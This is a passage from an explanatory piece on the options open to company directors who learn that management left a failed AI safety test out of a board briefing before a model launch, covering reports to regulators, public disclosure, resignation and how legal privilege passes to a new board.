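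Directors can also report the matter to a public authority, which the controlling shareholder can't replace. If the launch breaks the company's published safety framework, the California Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53. The SEC may investigate if a listed company has misled investors about its testing. Directors owe the company confidentiality, so they should take their own legal advice before handing over documents, and they should take it early, while they still have the documents.

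Public disclosure reaches staff, customers and investors at once, and pressures people who have no legal duty to act. It can also expose the evaluator, reveal how to misuse a dangerous model, or damage an innocent chief executive. The directors can limit the harm by publishing only what they have established, for instance that management left a failed safety test out of the board's briefing and that the model is about to launch.

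Resignation is a director's last option. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director has written about it. The same requirement doesn't apply when the controlling shareholder removes a director without cause, so a director who expects to be removed and has tried everything else may achieve more by resigning first with a precise letter. Resigning in the first week of an investigation mostly just lets the chief executive fill the seat. The disclosure requirement doesn't apply to OpenAI while it remains private.

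The order of these steps matters because a new board inherits the old one's files. Legal privilege belongs to the company, and in 1985 the US Supreme Court held in *CFTC v. Weintraub* that control of it passes to new management. If a chief executive replaces the directors, their successors can generally read the interview notes that the old board's lawyers made for the company, and can let the chief executive read them too. A promise to keep those notes from management therefore lasts only while the directors who made it remain in office. At a company whose chief executive holds most of the votes, the directors should never ask who wrote the evaluator's report, and their lawyers should keep anything that could identify the evaluator out of the notes.
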